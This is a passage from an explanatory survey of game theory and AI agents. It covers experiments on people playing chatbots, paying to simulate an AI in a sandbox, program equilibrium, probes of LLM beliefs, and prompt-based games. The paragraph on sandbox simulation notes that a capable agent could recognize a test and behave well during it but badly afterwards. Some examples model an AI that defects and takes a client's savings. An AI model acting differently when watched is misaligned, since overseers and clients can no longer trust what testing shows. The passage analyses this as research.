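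The subjects were 72 students, none from the economics department. Each played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, without seeing results in between. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, and over a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. The share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15%.

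Six of the eleven students who chose zero against the chatbots explained that the chatbots could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This cooperation is strange because the total prize is £3 whatever the players do.

Both beliefs were wrong. The researchers had used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both now very old models, and each model had chosen 50. The students who chose zero won anyway, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. An observer who saw only the students' choices and winnings might conclude that the students had understood their opponents.

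The difference between the two averages is not very reliable. Every student faced people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the chatbots only because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference falls to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in choices of zero, from 6% to 17%, holds up somewhat better but also just misses significance. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks seemed more likely to choose zero against the chatbots, but the paper gives the size of this group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so it is unclear how much more likely.

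### When others may be asking an AI

People may also change their behaviour when their human opponents might be taking advice from an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, compared two groups of about 80 people from the University of Bonn's pool of experimental subjects. Nobody in either group could use AI. One group knew that their partners couldn't either, while the other knew that some of their partners might be allowed to.

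They played two games in groups of four, once each. In the public goods game, each person has 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four members, so contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. In the weakest-link game, each person has 20 hours to spend on a joint project, and everyone receives 1.6 times the lowest number of hours any member spends. Any number of hours is an equilibrium if all four choose it, and 20 is best for everyone.

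| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| What people thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| What people expected others to contribute | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Hours spent on the joint project | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Hours people expected others to spend | 11.38 | 9.41 |

Contributions fell by 22% and hours by 18%. (The paper gives 29% and 21% because it measures the differences relative to the lower figures.) Both effects are about 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on contributions is only just significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test).

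Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the fall in contributions but expected hours to rise, because a partner who reasons well should recognize that everyone does best at 20 hours. But in this game, a little doubt about the others is enough to justify spending fewer hours. A player gives up 1 for each extra hour and gets back 1.6 only if all three partners spend at least as many hours, so the extra hour is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 62.5%. It is worthwhile if each partner independently has a 90% chance of spending that many hours, but not if each has an 85% chance. People expected partners who might use AI to spend fewer hours, so it was sensible for them to spend fewer too.

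The possibility of AI advice seems to have lowered contributions more by weakening a norm than by changing what people expected their partners to contribute. People expected almost the same contributions as before, but thought that their partners would consider a lower contribution appropriate. They also felt less close to their partners.

Whether AI advice would really make partners selfish depends on the chatbot. When the researchers described the games to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times and spending no hours 81 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and spending all 20 hours 95 times. A player who knows only that a partner may consult AI therefore has little basis for predicting what the partner will do.

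Results from other experiments conflict on how much people need to know about an AI before they react to it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, ran two-player games with 3,552 people and found less fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination when an AI decided for the other player. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, this happened only when people knew they faced an AI, not when they were unsure. They also cite a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which bots got more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage once their opponents learned that they were bots. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how the members behave, not on whether they are AI. Knowing that a player is an AI probably matters most in games played only once, where there is no earlier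 behaviour to judge by.

### Paying to simulate an opponent

People in these experiments knew less about AI opponents than about human ones. But an AI agent can be much easier to learn about than a person, because someone with access to its code can run a copy and see what it does. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to do this.

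In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, she and the company earn $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes everything, so she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, the company would defect too often for Alice to trust it, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. She then hires it only if it will cooperate. The company can't be completely honest in equilibrium, because Alice would stop paying for simulations and the company would start to cheat. Both have to randomize:

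- Compared with trusting blindly, simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected. She is indifferent if the AI defects 7% of the time.
- The company earns $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly. It is indifferent if she trusts it blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. If the programmer charged only $1,000, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. A lower fee therefore makes the AI more honest without making Alice simulate more often. If simulation cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away.

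The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. At a price of $7,000, if Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating costs her more than it could earn her, so she walks away without checking. The company then has no reason to become more honest.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. It hurts both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. In one of the paper's examples, two people consider starting a business in which one of them would protect their share of the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, they could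 steal the money, so the first would never agree to the partnership.

Simulation can hurt the player who simulates, because it lets the simulated player commit credibly. In the two-price bargaining model, for example, if buyers could read the seller's agent for free, the seller could credibly commit to not cutting its price, and buyers would be worse off on average.

### Software that rolls dice

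Alice's simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Running it many times would show her how often it cooperates but not what it will do next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation may then no longer make both players better off.

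In their version, Alice lends money to Bob's robot. Each gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses $100,000 to Bob. A simulation costs her $2,000 and reveals only the probability that the robot will cooperate. If it always cooperated, Bob could gain by making it defect 1% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the simulation. He can keep lowering the probability of cooperation to 83.3%, where trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average. She then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she never simulates, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks away.

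A safer option for Alice can solve the problem. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. She and Bob then earn $10,000 each if it cooperates, but she loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob earns much more when she trusts it fully, so he usually meets that rate. In equilibrium, he submits a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time with probability 92%, and one that always defects with probability 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She gains about $3,400 on average, and Bob gains about $17,200.

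Randomness can also protect cooperation. If the partner in the password example picks the password at random, this weaker kind of simulation doesn't reveal it, and the partnership can go ahead. The researchers prove that working out whether this kind of simulation would help is computationally hard for games in general, so there is no simple general rule.

Both papers assume that the robot in the sandbox is the one Alice will deal with, and that it can't tell she is testing it. The first assumption fails if a company shares the wrong code or changes it afterwards. The second becomes harder to satisfy as AI agents become more capable, and an agent that recognizes a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards.

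### Programs that read each other

When both players are software, each can read the other's code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium in 2004. In this equilibrium, players submit programs that see each other's code and then play for them, and no player can gain by submitting a different program.

In the prisoners' dilemma, one such program stays silent if its opponent's code is identical to its own and testifies otherwise. Two copies both stay silent and earn 1 each. A player who submitted anything else would face an opponent that testifies, and would earn at most 0. The copies cooperate even though they play only once, but an extra space in one copy's code would end the cooperation.

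Caspar Oesterheld's more flexible program stays silent with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do against it. When two copies play each other, each simulation starts another until one simulated copy stays silent without checking, and every copy above it then stays silent too. A program that always testified would face a silent opponent only 1% of the time and earn 0.02 on average, compared with 1 from cooperating.

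These programs have no private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds it, with the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a share, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, both types are equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects anything less. Country 1's best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. If country 2 is strong, the countries fight, and both expect less than they could get from a peaceful split.

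Suppose a strong country 2 could prove its strength by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, where an attack would reduce its payoff by 0.15. Country 1 would then offer 0.6 and attack the weak point anyway, leaving country 2 with 0.45, so country 2 refuses the inspection. Ordinary verifiable disclosure, which made used-car sellers reveal their battery scores, fails here because country 2 can't prove its strength without revealing the weak point. AI agents could have the same problem if the only way to prove something about themselves is to share their entire code.

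Transparent programs can make disclosure conditional. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program will offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and not exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each type of player at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it. This includes efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when players can report their types but not prove them. Under the split-the-difference rule, for example, a buyer with a value of 0.7 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 failed to trade. They would trade at 0.6 if each player's program proved that player's number on condition that the other program did the same and that the price was halfway between the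 two numbers.

If each program waited for the other to disclose first, neither ever would. The published version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), solves this in much the same way as Oesterheld did, with programs that sometimes disclose and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes them all do this at the same time. If the probability of this is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest possible payoff by submitting a different program.

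DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system is transparent enough for this. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and showing the code might give away the private information. They suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible.

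Transparency also doesn't determine which deal the programs should make. Country 1 and a strong country 2 both prefer any share between 0.6 and 0.8 to war, and the theorem allows all of these shares. If one developer's program accepts only 0.75 and the other's accepts only 0.65, the countries can still end up at war even though the programs read each other perfectly.

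## How language models form beliefs and act on them

Programs can read each other's code in these game-theoretic models, but no one can tell how a language model will play by reading its code. The code is mostly billions of numbers, so researchers have to study the model's behavior by experiment. An equilibrium prediction requires a player to read the evidence, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. A language model that misjudges its bids, haggles for too long or reveals too much could have failed at any of these steps, and its actions alone don't show which.

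### Reading beliefs from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the faulty step in three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three games. In the first, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent that plays A with a fixed probability unknown to the model. The second is a three-player poker game in which each player has one hidden card from a 20-card deck. The third is The Chameleon, a party game in which each of four players says one word related to a secret word. One player, the chameleon, doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

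As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded one of these lists just before the model chose its action. They then trained a probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to estimate something the model couldn't see, such as an opponent's card. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They also asked the model in words about the same hidden information.

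Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones about the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. They were less accurate only about the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder, untrained method. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which learned from hundreds or thousands of solved examples. But Llama must have computed part of the answer itself for the equilibrium and the opponent's type. When the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the facts in Llama's prompts instead of its internal numbers, the formula did no better than chance on those two. It came close to the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves.

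Beliefs were less accurate when a model had to combine several inferences. In one version of the two-action game, the prompt described two types of opponent and how often each plays A. Probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type played differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was no better when the types differed in their payoffs and the model first had to work out how each would play. Yet in this last version, Llama chose the best response to the actual type 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

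### Drift from Bayes' rule

Suppose the opponent plays A with probability 0.28 if it is type 1 and 0.63 if it is type 2. Under Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. Starting from even odds, one A raises the probability of type 2 to 69%, and a second raises it to 84%.

The models' internal beliefs at first changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in log odds and the changes the rule requires. For internal beliefs, this correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action game, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's later changes mostly went in the right direction but were too small. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start, and their fit also worsened.

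The probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama more easily than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end of a negotiation and cheating in the middle.

### From belief to action

The researchers call the models' errors in forming beliefs the observation–belief gap, and their failure to act well on those beliefs the belief–action gap. They measured the second gap in the two-action game by comparing the model's expected payoff with the payoff from best responding to its own internal belief. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random choice and perfect play, and acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96% of the rest.

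The 95% figure counts gains of any size, so it includes cases where a model gave the worse action only a small probability. Llama's 34%, however, shows that its losses were large. But the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The benchmark also assumes an opponent that never adapts, whereas the standard prompt warned that players may adapt, so some of the departures may have been reasonable precautions.

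Other departures came from a bias toward the letter A that was unrelated to strategy. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the bias followed the letter rather than the order of the options. Writing the model's internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. The researchers also changed the internal numbers directly to push models toward a different belief. In the two-action game, this moved their play in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

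The researchers could test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the developers don't give access to these models' internal numbers. GPT-5 and Claude reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs were usually much more accurate, and they had little bias toward either letter. Their updating still drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning. The gap between its stated beliefs and its actions nearly closed in two-action games but widened again in three-action games. Best responding to its own stated beliefs would have raised payoffs in 8.5% of the two-action games and 28.1% of the three-action games.

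### Scoring every decision

A player can lose a hand after a good decision or win it after a bad one, so Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored each decision separately in *Instrumenting Failure*. They had three small models (12 to 14 billion parameters) play five zero-sum games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. The basic runs contain about 1.2 million decisions. After each decision, they used a separate prompt to ask the model for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding.

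The researchers used a variant of counterfactual regret minimization to compute an equilibrium. They then used Bayes' rule to work out what a player should believe if the opponent follows that equilibrium. They measured the error in a belief as the amount of probability that would have to move to correct it. For example, someone who says 50–50 when the right answer is 75–25 has an error of 0.25.

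The models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have given an error of about 0.35. The models would have been closer to the benchmark if they had ignored their opponents' moves and kept the original odds, which would have given errors of 0.17 to 0.23. But the benchmark isn't always the right belief. One opponent always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards, and ignoring them would have been correct.

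The models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random choice. Some of this agreement was accidental, because the models often played the same action whatever the situation. When their actions mostly responded to the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points below chance for OLMo.

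Kingston and colleagues point out that the prompt about beliefs described an opponent that can't be exploited, while the prompt about actions didn't describe the opponent at all. A model may therefore have acted on a different belief from the one it stated. The fixed actions were also partly a result of the settings. When the researchers let the models choose their words slightly at random, the number of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent with a completely fixed action fell from 16 to 5, while the belief results hardly changed.

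### Learning to play an equilibrium

Agents that make such mistakes might still reach equilibrium if they play each other for long enough. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players can learn to play an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to the resulting forecast. The priors must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to anything that can happen.

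A player who gives the opponent's true strategy some probability can make badly wrong forecasts only a limited number of times, just as surprises are limited in the theory of reputation. Forecasts therefore become accurate, and players who best respond to accurate forecasts are close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that a player considers only opponents who always stay silent or always testify, but the opponent copies the player's previous move. Once the opponent has both stayed silent and testified, the player has ruled out every strategy it considered, and Bayes' rule no longer gives it a belief.

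It is hard for every player's prior to contain a grain of truth, because each player has to anticipate the others' strategies, which are best responses to the others' own priors. John Nachbar showed that this can lead to a contradiction if players must learn and respond perfectly in every situation that could arise. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that requiring this only in situations that actually arise avoids the contradiction, except in a class of games that includes matching pennies.

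Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts this argument to language models, which choose their words partly at random and so don't reliably best respond. The main result for such agents rests on five premises:

1. The game repeats forever, everyone sees every action, and the game is outside Norman's problematic class.
2. Each agent updates its beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule.
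3. Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies that includes the one its opponent is really using.
4. Play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu except the real one and any that present the agent with the same decision from then on.
5. Each agent draws one strategy from the menu at random, according to its current beliefs, and carries out a best response to it.

The fifth premise replaces the exact best response of the older theorem. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from responding to one randomly drawn strategy is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If the agent assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two strategies, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. The loss approaches zero as the agent approaches certainty.

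Kang proves that, from some round on, play is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds this takes or determine which equilibrium the agents reach. A related result shows that agents that only predict the next move and respond to it approach an equilibrium of the single round, such as both prisoners testifying in the prisoners' dilemma. Kang also extends the main result to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards.

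The evidence for the premises is mixed. Kang cites research suggesting that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way. But Sobotka and colleagues found that updating got worse within 15 rounds, and the theorem assumes it stays sound indefinitely. The gap between models' beliefs and their actions also casts doubt on the fifth premise. The third premise is doubtful when agents come from different developers and have private prompts, because the opponent may use a strategy that isn't among those the agent considers.

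Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, which played against copies of itself in five games, including the prisoners' dilemma and a market where a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds. The table shows how often play matched the equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200, given as a range across games.

| How the agent decides | Any equilibrium | Specified cooperative equilibrium | Specified cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown |
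|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses directly | 0–100% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicts the next move, then chooses | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infers a strategy, then plans ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The test in the first column is easy to pass. In the prisoners' dilemma, for instance, the outcome counts as a success whether both prisoners stay silent or both testify. An agent that chose directly scored 100% in four games and 0% in the fifth.

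The second column fits the theory's distinction between planning ahead and predicting one move. But in these runs the prompt described the cooperative strategies and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow them. The planning agent also had software that simulated possible strategies and picked the most profitable one, so the model only had to identify its opponent's strategy from a list. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can sustain a cooperative equilibrium as part of a well-designed planner, but not that it would do so unaided.

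### Cooperation in a game with a known end

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents running on Gemini Pro tended to cooperate instead of approaching a Nash equilibrium. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2. Each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. In the equilibrium of a single round, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Either could then raise its payoff to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

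The agents' behavior depended on the prompt. When it told them to maximize only their current-round payoff, they settled on the equilibrium bids. When it told them to maximize their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. They lowered their bids together when the prompt explained how both would gain by bidding less, recommended signaling this with a low bid, and told them to punish an opponent who took advantage. This shows that the agents could follow a cooperative strategy but is weak evidence that they would have chosen one themselves.

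In the second game, two firms choose how much to produce. In the one-round equilibrium, both produce 5 and each earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents reached 3.75 by round 5, but one raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and played its exact best response in the last round. Backward induction predicts an output of 5 in every round if both firms know all the payoffs. But these agents didn't know each other's payoffs, and Kreps and Wilson's theory of reputation would also predict cooperation that collapses near the end.

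Yao and colleagues explain this with a payoff function that adds concern for the other agent's payoff and a penalty for acting differently from that agent. The weights on these two terms can change every round, so they can be set to fit almost any single action. The function therefore describes the agents' choices better than it predicts them.

The results are consistent with Kang's theorem. The theorem applies to games without a known end, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium agents will reach. That may be the most important question for an economist who wants to forecast prices.

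### Equilibrium with mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to allow for players' mistakes. In its most common form, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff). When λ is 0, the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as λ grows, the player's choice approaches a best response. Players also account for one another's mistakes when they calculate expected payoffs.

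In the first entry game, building lowers the high-cost incumbent's payoff by 2 if the entrant comes in and by 1 if the entrant stays out, so in ordinary equilibrium this incumbent never builds. With λ = 1, it builds 12% of the time if it is sure of entry and 27% of the time if it is sure there will be none, because players make a mistake more often when it lowers their payoff less.

Quantal response can also change what players do when they have no dominant strategy. Suppose that in matching pennies the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, except that the player who wants the coins to match gets 4 if both show heads. In Nash equilibrium, this player still chooses heads half the time, because only that keeps the opponent indifferent. The opponent chooses heads 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the player who wants a match chooses heads about 72% of the time, and the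 opponent about 39%.

Multiplying every payoff by ten wouldn't change a Nash equilibrium, but it would make mistakes rarer under quantal response if λ stays the same. Quantal response could help explain inaccurate bluffing in a game where bluffing errors barely reduce a player's payoff. It can't explain why Llama prefers the letter A, because swapping the labels doesn't change the payoffs. It also can't explain why rewording an auction's rules changes the bids, unless λ changes with the wording.

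### Beliefs that experience never corrects

In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993, each player best responds to beliefs that fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen in other situations. For example, an entrant might stay out of a market because it wrongly expects the incumbent to fight rather than accommodate it. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since the entrant would gain by entering, but it doesn't discover its mistake because it never enters. Kang's proof uses a related idea, in which players best respond to forecasts that are nearly correct for the situations they reach.

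In a self-confirming equilibrium, mistakes persist only where a player gets no evidence against them. If the entrant entered once by accident, or simulated the incumbent, its behavior could change permanently. In an ordinary equilibrium, neither would change anything, because the entrant already knows the incumbent's strategy. The concept seems to fit an AI agent that always avoids a supplier because of something in its training data. It doesn't fit the customers who kept buying from dishonest repair experts, or the Llama agent that kept trusting false announcements, because both had evidence of their mistakes.

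### A game between prompts

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats prompts as the strategies. Each principal chooses a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt and the available information into probabilities over actions. In equilibrium, neither principal can gain by changing only its own prompt. If there are finitely many prompts, an equilibrium exists, though the principals may have to choose their prompts at random. The model doesn't have to hold coherent beliefs or best respond to them.

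Suppose the bidding game from Yao and colleagues lasts ten rounds and each principal chooses between two prompts. A "selfish" prompt makes the agent maximize its payoff in each round. A "cooperative" prompt makes it bid 0.1 until the other agent bids more, and 0.5 from then on. Two cooperative agents earn 9 each. A selfish agent facing a cooperative one earns at most 1.21 in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other nine, or 5.71 in total, so neither principal would switch from cooperative to selfish. Two selfish prompts are also an equilibrium, because each agent earns 5 and a principal that switched to the cooperative prompt would get about 4.85.

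A third prompt could tell the agent to cooperate for nine rounds and best respond in the last. Against a cooperative agent, an agent with this prompt earns 9 × 0.9 + 1.21 = 9.31, more than the 9 it would earn by cooperating in all ten rounds, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears once principals can choose this prompt. The prediction therefore depends on which prompts the principals think of and whether the model follows them reliably.

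Zhu shows that, against a fixed opponent, a principal can never do better by choosing among prompts than by choosing the model's actions directly, because prompts may not be able to produce every pattern of play. Having more prompts to choose from can't hurt the principal in that case, but it can in a game, because the opponent may respond to the wider choice. Unlike the other approaches, this one also predicts that if a developer updates the model, the same prompts may lead to different actions, and the principals may need new prompts even though their payoffs haven't changed.
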